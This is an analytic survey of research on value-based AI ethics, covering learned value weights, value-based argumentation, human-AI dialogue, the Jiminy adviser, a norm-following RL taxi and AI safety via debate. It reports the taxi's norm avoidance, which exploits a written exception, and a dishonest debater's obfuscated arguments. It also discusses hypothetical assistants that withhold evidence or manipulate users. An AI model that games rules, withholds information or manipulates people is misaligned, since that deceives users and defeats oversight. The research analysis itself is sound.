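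But multiplying each group's average answer by its share of the sample and adding the results just gives the average answer of the whole sample, so the two values don't affect the outcome. The method amounts to an opinion poll that permits anything with an average answer above the midpoint. It doesn't protect a couple who want to adopt if most of their neighbours disapprove. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian and has the risks that come with that, and that it assumes someone already knows the society's values.

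### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

If designers can't be trusted to write down the measure of a value, a program might learn it. A group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid has extended Montes and Sierra's work in this way, using machine learning. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with two steps. First, people compare pairs of action sequences with respect to one named value and say how strongly they prefer one to the other. A neural network learns a reward function for that value from these comparisons, using the same formula as the reward models behind chatbots. Then the program uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate, from an agent's behavior, how much weight the agent gives each value.

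A chatbot's reward model merges everything people care about into one score. Here each value keeps its own function, and anyone can read the weights that combine them. The weights are easy to misread, however. In one example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the slower, greener motorway route even though efficiency has the larger weight. Measuring time or fuel in different units could reverse the choice.

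Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise has to balance professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives above all else. The learned functions agreed with the true ones on about 99 per cent of comparisons, and the program recovered simulated firefighters' weights to within 0.002. In the other, drivers cross part of the Shanghai road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned functions were right every time, but this test was easy because the network received fuel use, discomfort and travel time as inputs, and each value was one of those three.

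The drivers' weights were harder to recover. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted the driver's routes perfectly, because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the driver's choices couldn't show which of the two mattered. On random pairs of routes, including bad ones, it predicted the driver's preference 95 per cent of the time. This may be good enough for route planning. But if most cars became electric and the link between speed and fuel changed, the program would start making sacrifices for sustainability, which this driver doesn't value.

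*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) deals with whole societies, whose members differ from one another. Its method learns one shared meaning for each value, groups agents who give the values similar weights, and trains a policy for each group. During training, the program repeatedly prompts agents to compare new examples of behaviour.

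In a smaller version of the firefighter simulation, 15 agents had five different sets of weights. The program found four groups in eight runs out of ten and five in the other two. The groups' weights correctly predicted 96.8 per cent of the agents' preferences, compared with 92.2 per cent for an existing algorithm. Less than half of the groups' weights produced optimal policies, meaning that no other policy did better on one value without doing worse on the other, though most came close. The second simulation, of a car that has to reach its destination, keep pedestrians safe and avoid bumps, had 28 agents with 14 sets of weights. The program put the agents into four to six groups and predicted 90.8 per cent of their preferences, barely better than the existing algorithm's 89.0 per cent. The measure of comfort it learned matched the agents' judgements only 75 per cent of the time. Using fewer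 groups makes a society easier to describe, but agents with unusual priorities get a policy based on other agents' priorities.

All these agents were programs that weighed up their values exactly as the method assumes, so the results show that it can recover such weights when they exist, but not that people have them. The simulations also made the task easier than it would be in reality. In the experiments on individual agents, the strength of each preference came from the true reward function, without the noise of human ratings, and the method estimated weights from the agent's complete policy rather than a sample of its behaviour. The Madrid group has tried a related method on real data in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), but only for one-off choices and not yet for sequences of decisions.

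Both 2026 papers also assume that the members of a society largely agree on what each value means and disagree only about its importance. The Madrid researchers think this is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, but admit that it may not hold in a multicultural society. Fairness, for instance, can mean that people get back as much as they give or that everyone does the same amount of work. If people disagree about the meaning, averaging their comparisons may produce a measure of fairness that matches nobody's definition.

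## Arguments weighed by the values they promote

When people rank their values differently, a designer can keep each ranking separate and work out which conclusions it supports, rather than averaging their opinions. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, developed a way of doing this for disputes in law and ethics, where two sides may accept the same facts, understand each other's arguments and still disagree about what to do.

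### Which arguments can stand together

The method builds on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung disregarded the content of arguments and looked only at which of them attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" lists every pair (X, Y) such that X attacks Y. Dung then defined what someone could reasonably accept:

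- A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attack each other.
- A set defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of the set attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set.

Suppose one politician wants to raise taxes to make society more equal and another wants to lower them to encourage enterprise. Their arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. Under Dung's theory, both positions are defensible and there is no basis for choosing between them. Bench-Capon uses this dispute in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) to show that the theory leaves out how people rank values. The politicians may agree about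 the effects of each policy and think equality and enterprise are both good, and disagree only about which matters more.

### Attacks that fail

A value-based argumentation framework adds a set of values, a function val that gives the value each argument promotes, and a set of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values. The term comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that the force of an argument depends on the people it addresses. For an audience a,

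$$X \text{ defeats}_a\ Y \iff X \text{ attacks } Y \text{ and not } \mathrm{val}(Y) >_a \mathrm{val}(X)$$

where $>_a$ means "ranks higher for a". An attack therefore fails only if the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds. The rest of Dung's theory stays the same, with "defeats" in place of "attacks". In the tax dispute, an audience that puts equality first has one preferred extension, which contains the argument for raising taxes.

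Bench-Capon proved that if a framework has no cycle of attacks in which every argument promotes the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it isn't empty. Any cycle in such a framework involves at least two values, so somewhere in it an argument with the value the audience ranks lowest attacks an argument with a higher one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. A simple procedure then finds the extension: accept every argument that has no remaining attacker, delete the arguments these defeat, and repeat until every argument has been accepted or deleted. The proof assumes that the audience has ranked all the values. Someone with no preference between equality and enterprise still faces two preferred extensions.

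For one audience, the time this procedure takes grows only in proportion to the number of attacks. Checking an argument against all possible audiences is much harder, because two values have 2 rankings, three have 6 and ten have more than 3.6 million. The survey *Value-based Argumentation*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, reports a 2004 result that deciding whether at least one ranking supports an argument is NP-complete, like finding a useful social law. Deciding whether every ranking supports it was shown in the same year to be coNP-complete. A single ranking can prove a "yes" to the first question or a "no" to the second, and that ranking is easy to check. Bench-Capon didn't expect the difficulty to matter much in practice, because many disputes involve only two values.

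### Hal and Carla's insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that isn't his fault. Before collapsing into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation?

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Hal may use someone else's property to save his life | Life | – |
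| B: It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights | Property | A |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | B |
| D: Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he can't pay, and has no duty to pay | Life | C |

Under Dung's original theory, D, an argument on behalf of poor diabetics, makes it wrong for Hal to save himself. Nothing attacks D, so D is accepted and C is rejected. Without C to defeat it, B is accepted and A is rejected.

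Values give a more sensible result:

| | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| D's attack on C | Succeeds | Fails |
| C's attack on B | C has already fallen | Succeeds |
| B's attack on A | Fails | B has already fallen |
| Accepted arguments | A, B, D | A, C, D |

Both audiences conclude that Hal was justified, but for different reasons. For people who put life first, his life matters more than Carla's property. For people who put property first, compensation means he has not infringed her rights. The two audiences still disagree about whether he has to pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, as with A and D, and subjectively acceptable if only some do, as with B and C. Objectively acceptable arguments are useful in a dispute because people can agree on them without first agreeing on their values.

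The property-first audience accepts both C and D, although D attacks C. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument in D's position "ineffective" because the audience doesn't act on it, even though nothing has refuted it. This seems a fair description of someone who regrets Hal's poverty but still makes him pay.

Whether an argument is objectively acceptable depends on which other arguments are included, so adding one can change the result. Suppose someone adds argument F, that Hal endangered Carla's life by taking her insulin. F promotes life and attacks A, while C attacks F, because Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly. For an audience that puts life first, C is defeated, so F defeats A and Hal was wrong. For an audience that puts property first, C defeats F and Hal was justified, so people must now rank property above life to accept that he could take property to save his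 life.

Bench-Capon resolves this by adding the fact that Carla had plenty of insulin. He treats fact as a value that every audience ranks first, since ranking it lower would be wishful thinking. The fact defeats F, and both audiences accept A again. But if someone claims that Carla did not have plenty, the two factual arguments attack each other and promote the same value, so the theorem no longer applies. The life-first audience then has two preferred extensions, one in which Hal was justified and one in which he wasn't, and can choose between them only by finding out how much insulin Carla had.

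### How people judge the same case

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments on whether people weigh arguments by the values they promote. In the first, 64 students at an Argentine university read almost the same story and four similar arguments. They said which values each argument promoted, how they ranked the values, which arguments were incompatible and which won.

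In the experiments, people mostly accepted the arguments that promoted the values they cared about, regardless of which arguments they saw as attacking each other. They seldom accepted arguments that should have been acceptable under every ranking of the values. They often thought one argument promoted several values to different degrees, whereas Bench-Capon's framework allows only one value per argument.

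The researchers point out that this doesn't make the framework wrong as a standard for good reasoning, because people often reason badly. But Bench-Capon presents it as a model of persuasion, and the results raise doubts about that use. If people who put property first reject Hal's defence just because it appeals to life, showing them that their own ranking supports it may not persuade them.

The researchers also define a version with numbers, in which the strength of an argument X is

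$$\mathrm{strength}(X)=\sum_{v} v(X)\times \mathrm{importance}(v)$$

where v(X) is the degree to which X promotes value v. An attack then fails only if the argument under attack is stronger. This removes a serious weakness of plain rankings, which let an argument about a tiny risk to life withstand any argument about property, however great the loss. If life has an importance of 3 and property 1, an argument that promotes life to degree 0.1 has a strength of 0.3 and loses to one that fully promotes property. But someone has to supply the numbers, which is the difficulty that Serramia's ratings of norms ran into.

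### The ant's reasons to break a rule

Lawyers and philosophers wrote the arguments about Hal, but an autonomous agent has to produce its own. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a way to do this from a model of the world that consists of states and the transitions between them. Each transition is a joint action, made up of one simultaneous action by each agent, whether or not the agents are cooperating. Labels on each transition show which values it promotes (+), demotes (−) or leaves unchanged (=).

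The agent then fills in a template: in the current circumstances, we should perform this action, to reach these new circumstances, which will achieve this goal, which will promote this value. The resulting argument can be attacked using a list of 17 critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action has a side effect that demotes another value, and whether other agents could act in ways that produce a different result. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek bring values into a different framework, which builds arguments from premises and rules.

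Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, use such a model to argue that agents must sometimes violate norms. Their example is Aesop's fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses and the grasshopper starves. Each state records whether each of them is alive, how much food each has, and the season. The main transitions are:

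| State | Joint action | Next state or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, neither has food | Both work | Winter, both have plenty |
| Summer, neither has food | Ant works, grasshopper plays | Winter, only the ant has food |
| Summer, neither has food | Both play | Winter, neither has food and both will die |
| Winter, only the ant has food | Grasshopper asks, ant gives | Both live |
| Winter, only the ant has food | Grasshopper asks, ant refuses | The grasshopper dies |

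Playing promotes pleasure and working demotes it. If the ant refuses to share its surplus food, it can feast on it, which promotes the ant's own pleasure but demotes the grasshopper's life.

The same model fits the parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father feeds a son who has wasted his money. A designer could enforce the fable's moral by deleting the transition in which the ant gives, or the parable's by deleting the one in which the ant refuses. This would be regimentation, which Bench-Capon and Modgil object to for the same reason they object to the bollards in the park.

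This work draws on the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that sensible people reason carefully about a hard moral problem once and condense the answer into a principle, so that they don't have to repeat the reasoning next time. On this view, a norm is a summary of earlier reasoning about values. If following it would damage the value it was meant to serve, or a more important one, the agent should reason from the values again.

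Values can also help an agent decide how to break a norm. British drivers must keep left, but a driver behind a parked lorry can't keep left and still make progress. If nothing is coming, the driver can cross to the right and pass safely. Driving along the pavement would also get past the lorry, but might injure pedestrians. If a car is approaching, most people would rather wait, because they value safety above progress.

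In some cases, weighing the values doesn't show which choice is right. Suppose the ant has agreed to pay the grasshopper for singing, but the harvest fails and there is only enough food for one of them. An ant that puts justice first will keep the agreement and starve, while one that puts its own life first will break it. Bench-Capon and Modgil think either choice can be justified, and cite Thomas Aquinas's view that taking what one urgently needs to survive isn't really theft.

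### The same ant with different labels

The verdict depends as much on the labels on the transitions as on the ranking. Bench-Capon and Modgil offer three ways to describe the ant's decision in winter. The last column of the table shows the verdict for an ant that ranks justice first, then mercy and the grasshopper's life, and its own pleasure last.

| What the decision is about | Refusing promotes | Giving promotes | The ant should |
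|---|---|---|---|
| A feast or a life | The ant's pleasure | The grasshopper's life | Give |
| Punishing idleness | Justice | Mercy | Refuse |
| Paying for the singing | The ant's pleasure | Justice | Give |

The food, the season and the ant's priorities are the same in every row, so whether the grasshopper survives depends on how someone labelled two transitions. MedEthEx had a similar weakness, since changing one score by one point could reverse its advice.

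Bench-Capon and Modgil give reasons for their labels. They support the punishment reading with simulations in which norms collapsed unless violators were punished, and add that the father in the parable can afford mercy because his son has repented. These are good arguments about how to build the model, but a person has to settle them before the ant can reason. An agent that meets an unforeseen situation has no labels for it, yet this is when Bench-Capon and Modgil want it to reason from values.

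### Where an acceptable ranking might come from

Even when people agree on which values each argument promotes, how they rank those values can decide the outcome. In one of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples, the British government wants to reduce road deaths. It can install speed cameras, which intrude on people's privacy and so demote freedom, or educate motorists, which costs money. If cameras would slow drivers down and slower driving would save lives, a government that ranks its budget first, then life, then freedom will install them. A government that still puts its budget first but ranks freedom above life will do nothing, because it won't accept cameras and can't afford education.

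Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that ranking freedom first, then budget, then life would lead to choosing education. This seems to be a slip, because the cost of education defeats the argument for it unless life ranks above budget.

Bench-Capon and Modgil propose to take rankings of values from the society in which the agent will work, starting with its courts. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson because Post had never had possession of the fox. A dissenting judge argued that hunting vermin was useful and deserved encouragement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon read the decision as ranking clear law above useful activity. A program called AGATHA infers a ranking from a whole set of cases, building theories until it finds the ranking that best explains the decisions.

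Bench-Capon and Modgil's other source is stories, particularly fables and parables, which people tell to recommend some values over others. These stories usually make the values and the right choice clear, but their lessons can conflict. An agent that learned from both the ant's refusal to help the grasshopper and the father's forgiveness of the prodigal son would still need to know which story applied. Court decisions also vary by place and change over time, and a legal system can rank values badly. Bench-Capon and Modgil assume that a society's morality is at least compatible with its legal decisions, which wouldn't have been a safe assumption in many periods of history.

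They decided against machine learning because they were interested in exceptions. In their view, a norm that a program finds in data gets its authority from the number of cases that support it, so the method is bad at finding exceptions, although it is good at finding rules. In law, a single decision by a high enough court can create an exception. This is a reasonable objection to learning norms by counting cases, but it is less convincing as a reason to avoid learning altogether, because AGATHA also rates theories more highly when they explain more cases. The Madrid group's later methods learn how much weight people give to values rather than which rules they follow, so these methods could in principle recommend an exception that nobody had made before.

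Several rankings of values may fit the same decisions equally well. Bench-Capon and Modgil don't see this as a fault, since agents with somewhat different values might suit different social roles, and giving every agent the same ranking would impose the designer's morality.

### Rules, consequences and virtues

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, compares virtue-based agents, which act on a good ranking of values, with two more familiar designs. Deontological agents follow rules, and consequentialist agents choose the action with the best results. In all three cases, the designer does the ethical thinking and the agent only has to behave well.

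| Agent | How to build it | Where it works best | Its excuse when things go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Remove forbidden actions | Small systems whose designer can foresee every situation | It obeyed the rules |
| Consequentialist | Search ahead and score the results, like a chess program | Large but well-defined problems | It maximised expected utility |
| Virtue-based | Generate arguments and weigh them by a ranking of values | Problems too ill-defined to model fully | It preferred these values and accepted these arguments |

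To decide which rankings are virtuous, Bench-Capon uses Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up to personal fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher needs above someone else's more basic ones. An ant that would rather feast than save a starving grasshopper is selfish by this test, unless it is justly punishing the grasshopper for its idleness. Bench-Capon thinks either punishing the grasshopper or tolerating a first offence could be ethical.

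He then supposes that the grasshopper has a gun, which the designer's model of the world leaves out. A consequentialist ant calculates that refusing is safe, refuses, and gets shot, so it has chosen wrongly. A deontological ant whose rules forbid giving food also gets shot, but by its own standard it did the right thing. A virtue-based ant can add the grasshopper's threat to its own arguments and hand over the food to save its life. If it refuses because it wrongly thinks the grasshopper is bluffing, it has been foolish but not unethical.

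This comparison is biased towards the virtue-based ant, because most of its advantage comes from its ability to take in new arguments, not from its virtues. A consequentialist ant could also add the gun to its model and work out that refusing would be fatal. Bench-Capon says that such adaptability is hard to build into software, but the virtue-based ant needs it too, since it has to understand the threat and judge whether to believe it. He acknowledges that an agent open to other agents' arguments can also be misled by their lies, and that estimating risks and probabilities adds another step that may be unreliable. He compared the designs by reasoning about one small scenario and didn't test working agents against each other.

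Bench-Capon's strongest claim for the virtue-based agent is that people would find its excuses easier to understand and judge. He imagines a chess program that can force a draw in a team match that its side needs to win. A consequentialist program takes the draw because it considers only its own game. A virtue-based program would have the team's need for a win among its arguments, perhaps because a teammate had supplied it. If the program still took the draw, anyone could see that it had put its own record first. But such an explanation covers only the arguments and labels the agent was given. An ant that let the grasshopper starve could truthfully explain that it had put justice above mercy, but this would leave out that its designer had chosen to call the refusal just.

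## Dialogue and debate as routes to alignment

The designer wrote all of the ant's arguments before it met the grasshopper. Some researchers instead want people and machines to exchange arguments while a decision is still open. Their proposals come from both formal argumentation and machine-learning safety, and the two groups of proposals rest on nearly opposite assumptions about whether the machine is honest.

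### A public record of reasons

Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (2017) discusses Bostrom's worry that a powerful machine might achieve its operators' goals in ways that harm them. Modgil's example is a machine told to maximise human happiness. It might find that people's circumstances have little effect on how happy they feel, and manipulate them into spending more and more of their lives in virtual reality.

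One proposed remedy was for machines to learn values by watching people and asking them questions. Modgil objected that people often behave badly and are often unsure what is right when a technology is new. When fertility treatment raised such questions in Britain, the government appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry, which led to a law in 1990. Modgil wants people and machines to deliberate in a similar way. The machine would contribute information and foresight, and the people would contribute values. The proposal draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved for producing and checking arguments in conversation. On their theory, people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe, but they do better in groups whose members want the truth.

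In a formal dialogue of this kind, each participant has private beliefs, and whatever it asserts goes into a public record B. The arguments that anyone could build from B, with the attacks between them, make up one of Dung's frameworks, $AF_B$. Then

$$\text{the dialogue establishes } \alpha \iff \alpha \text{ is the conclusion of a justified argument in } AF_B$$

A simpler scoring method uses the tree of replies. A statement is winning if nobody has attacked it or if every reply that attacks it is losing. Asking "why?" counts as an attack, which the speaker can defeat by giving a reason. The two methods agree if the participants play "logically perfectly", meaning they make every argument that the record and the rules of the dialogue allow.

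Participants can also put rankings of values into the record. An ordinary value-based framework takes each audience's ranking as given. In the extended version that Modgil favours, "safety matters more than privacy" is itself an argument, which attacks the attack that it overrules. This is an improvement because others can attack that argument in turn, and so challenge the ranking during the dialogue. But as of 2017, the agreement of the two ways of scoring such dialogues was still a conjecture.

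The guarantee covers only what is in the record. If a machine has information about a drug's dangerous side effect but never discloses it, the dialogue can establish that the patient should take the drug. Perfect play doesn't prevent this, because it requires only the arguments that follow from what someone has already said.

### Inquiry instead of persuasion

In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) adapted the proposal to language models. They point out that most formal dialogues model persuasion, in which one side wins and the other loses. Each side builds its arguments separately and can't attack its own arguments. In an inquiry, the participants care more about finding the right answer than winning, so two of them may each supply half of an argument, and either may attack its own arguments.

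In their main example, an assistant helping to plan a holiday knows the user's budget and tastes in weather and landscape, and offers a week in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami. When the assistant asks why, the user replies that Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant plans the trip to Miami and, ideally, remembers the reason for next time.

Both offers fit the argument scheme that Atkinson and Bench-Capon use for arguments about actions, with a holiday as the goal and pleasure as the value. The user's point about labour practices answers one of the scheme's critical questions, whether the action demotes another value. The arguments for Dubai and Miami attack each other, and the labour argument defeats the one for Dubai, so the argument for Miami stands. If the user had mentioned the labour practices without citing Amnesty, the labour argument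 would have been incomplete, and the assistant should have asked for evidence. The objection wouldn't have counted until someone supplied it.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect the formal guarantees to hold if the participants are honest and exhaustive, meaning that they make every move the rules allow. They consider this assumption reasonable because the aims are collaborative. But those are the designers' aims, and a trained model may not share them. Suppose the assistant earns a commission on hotels in Miami and has read a report of labour abuses there. If it withholds the report, the record contains an objection to Dubai and none to Miami, and the dialogue establishes Miami as before.

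The rule about "why?" also has a drawback. In a second example, a user wants abortion to be illegal and says that the right to life takes precedence over a woman's right to choose. The program asks why, which defeats the user's original claim until the user gives a reason for the ranking. This makes people examine their values, but it also means that a program that keeps asking can win because the user runs out of time or words. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say that the program should explore the user's ethical reasoning and not try to persuade, but the scoring doesn't enforce this.

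The paper is a research plan and doesn't test a complete system. In early trials, language models could name the scheme that an argument used but confused similar schemes, and the paper lists dialogue as a remaining weakness. Models have improved a lot since then, so these are now smaller obstacles. The larger one is that a model can handle every scheme perfectly and still leave something out.

### An adviser that speaks for several parties

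A holiday assistant has one user to consult, but many devices affect people who disagree. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) imagine a house whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. Under the family's norms, the house should tell the parents but not the police. The manufacturer doesn't want to report its customers to the police unless the law requires it, as it does here. The program resolves the conflict with a ranking of values that puts legality first, so the house calls the police. This result depends on how the program compares sets of values. They tried two methods, and the second left a tie.

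Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the overall ranking because the parties might never agree on one. Each stakeholder instead supplies a set of norms in advance, and the program builds arguments from them. It looks for a solution in four stages:

1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms recommend on their own.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework.
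3. It pools the norms themselves, so that one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. It applies rules of its own about whose norms take priority in which circumstances.

The program can stop at any stage where the recommendations don't conflict. The main example is a smart speaker in Norway that has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. The table shows each argument and the arguments that attack it.

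| Argument | Source of the norm | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the law | Law | Privacy, Collect |
| Privacy: protect the users' privacy | Household | Obey the law, Collect |
| Report the danger to the authorities | Household | Privacy |
| Collect data without permission | Manufacturer | Privacy, GDPR |
| GDPR: comply with the EU's data protection regulation | Law and manufacturer together | Collect |

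The last argument appears only at the third stage. The law requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, but one of the manufacturer's norms is needed to establish that a company registered in Norway does business there.

| Stage | Recommendations that can stand together |
|---|---|
| 1. Each stakeholder alone | Law: obey the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
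| 2. Pooled arguments | Either collect data and report, or protect privacy |
| 3. Pooled norms | Obey the law, report and comply with the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| 4. Priorities | Obey the law, report and comply with the GDPR |

Pooling the norms made things worse here because it turned two options into three. At the fourth stage, the adviser's rules put the law above the manufacturer whenever a device collects data, and above the household whenever there is a grave danger. The law's arguments then defeat both Privacy and Collect, so nothing is left to attack Report. The speaker reports what it heard, although the household's own norms favoured privacy over reporting.

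The program can explain this by going back through the attacks, but the explanation takes for granted the list of conflicts, which the stakeholders are assumed to share. One listed conflict is between obeying the law and protecting privacy, which is odd when the law in question includes the GDPR. That entry determines whether the device informs on its owners. If we delete it and keep all the norms and priorities, the law's arguments still defeat Collect, but nothing defeats Privacy, and Privacy defeats Report. The adviser's recommendation is then for the speaker to protect the household's privacy and not to report the danger.

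Liao and colleagues also don't say who writes the priority rules, and assume that someone supplies them for each kind of application. As a precaution against self-serving stakeholders, they don't let a stakeholder use its own contested reading of the facts to trigger a rule that puts its norms first. They also sensibly propose that in sensitive applications the adviser stop at the earliest stage that resolves the conflict, so that it favours one party only when it must.

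Stakeholders take no part in the speaker's decision because stored norms represent them. The University of Luxembourg, where van der Torre works, calls this system the Autonomous Jiminy and lists a later project called Dialogue Jiminy.

### A taxi that learns from the argument

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by van der Torre, raises practical objections to the adviser. The adviser has to do heavy computation while the device is running. It approves actions beforehand and can't learn from how they turn out, so it may allow a step that makes a worse violation unavoidable later. Because the device stores everyone's norms, a manufacturer that wants to keep secrets has a reason to disclose as little as possible.

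Alcaraz therefore uses the adviser as a judge during training. After each action, a program translates the agent's situation into simple facts, such as "on the road" or "parking space nearby". Models of the stakeholders turn these facts into arguments about whether each norm applies. For a norm against stopping on the road, for example, the taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, and the police argue that the exemption lapses if there is a parking space nearby. The judge combines the arguments and computes the smallest set that contains everything it defends. If the norm is in that set and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1. The computation takes only about 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

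The agent learns two estimates for each action a in each state s: $Q_R(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect, and $Q_V(s,a)$, the total of the violation signals. It chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in M(s)}Q_R(s,a),\qquad M(s)=\arg\max_{a}Q_V(s,a)$$

so it first narrows its options to those with the fewest expected violations and then picks the most rewarding. Suppose a customer is waiting at the roadside, there is a parking space nearby and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

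| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. Subtracting a penalty for each violation would be simpler, but a large enough reward could then outweigh any fixed penalty. After training, the operator can protect the stakeholders' secrets by removing their models, and can reconnect the models to investigate an accident.

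Alcaraz tested the design with a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid and two possible passengers, one on the road and one beside a parking area. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In the first version of the test, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77, two points below the maximum possible without a violation. In the second, it reached the maximum of 140.5, again without violations. In the third, it coped when the experimenter randomly cancelled the exception to the speed limit. In the fourth, an agent that tolerated one expected violation took a short cut across the pavement, while the strict agent did not.

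The taxi company's model allows a taxi with a passenger to speed when it is running late, and it counts any taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late. In the second version, waiting carried no penalty before the taxi had a passenger, so the taxi learned to wait for evening, pick up its passenger and then speed. It committed no violation, because the judge agreed that the exception applied. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and the thesis proposes ways to limit it. Norm avoidance is a form of specification gaming that exploits written rules instead of a reward function. Anyone can read the rule that the taxi exploited, which makes the fault easier to repair than one hidden in a reward model, but someone first has to notice that the taxi is waiting for evening.

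The tests show that a learning agent can follow the outcome of an argument in a very small world. Alcaraz wrote both sides of the argument, so the tests don't show that real stakeholders could supply them. The thesis also includes an algorithm that extracts exceptions to known norms from data about behaviour, to reduce the amount of writing by hand. The stakeholders' arguments are readable, but they are used only during training, and the trained taxi relies on a set of learned numbers.

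### Debate between two machines

Safety researchers, by contrast, started from a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method needs people who can tell which of two answers is better, and they can't if the answers rest on work too complex for them to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a solution in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model take turns making short statements in support of rival answers. A person then decides which copy gave the more true and useful information, and that copy gets the reward.

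Irving and colleagues also use a holiday as an example. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, not research every destination. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

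Their theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Imagine a judge who can perform only a number of steps polynomial in the length of the question. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. With one helper who offers proofs, the judge can also confirm answers to questions in NP. With two competing debaters who play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical question of this kind is whether the following is true:

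$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\forall x_n\;\varphi(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

In a statement of the form ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, …), each x is either true or false, and φ is a logical formula. One debater defends the statement and chooses the values marked ∃ ("there is"), while the opponent chooses those marked ∀ ("for all"). They choose in order from left to right, and the judge then checks whether φ holds for the chosen values. If the statement is true, its defender can win whatever the opponent chooses, and if it is false, the opponent can win. With 20 variables, the judge checks only one of 1,048,576 possible combinations.

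Perfect play is a strong assumption, because finding the right reply may take an infeasible amount of computation. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by offering a long argument that must contain a wrong step, but one that neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge where the argument fails.

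Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability, and the prover then challenges one of these estimates. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and no longer has to find the flaw. The three researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. Many arguments aren't stable. For example, a conclusion that needs 100 independent steps, each 99 per cent certain, has a 37 per cent chance of being right, but at 99.9 per cent per step the chance is 90 per cent.

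The first experiments, in the 2018 paper, used images. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing a pixel. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent with six that the debaters chose. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, which removes much of the difficulty of judging a debate.

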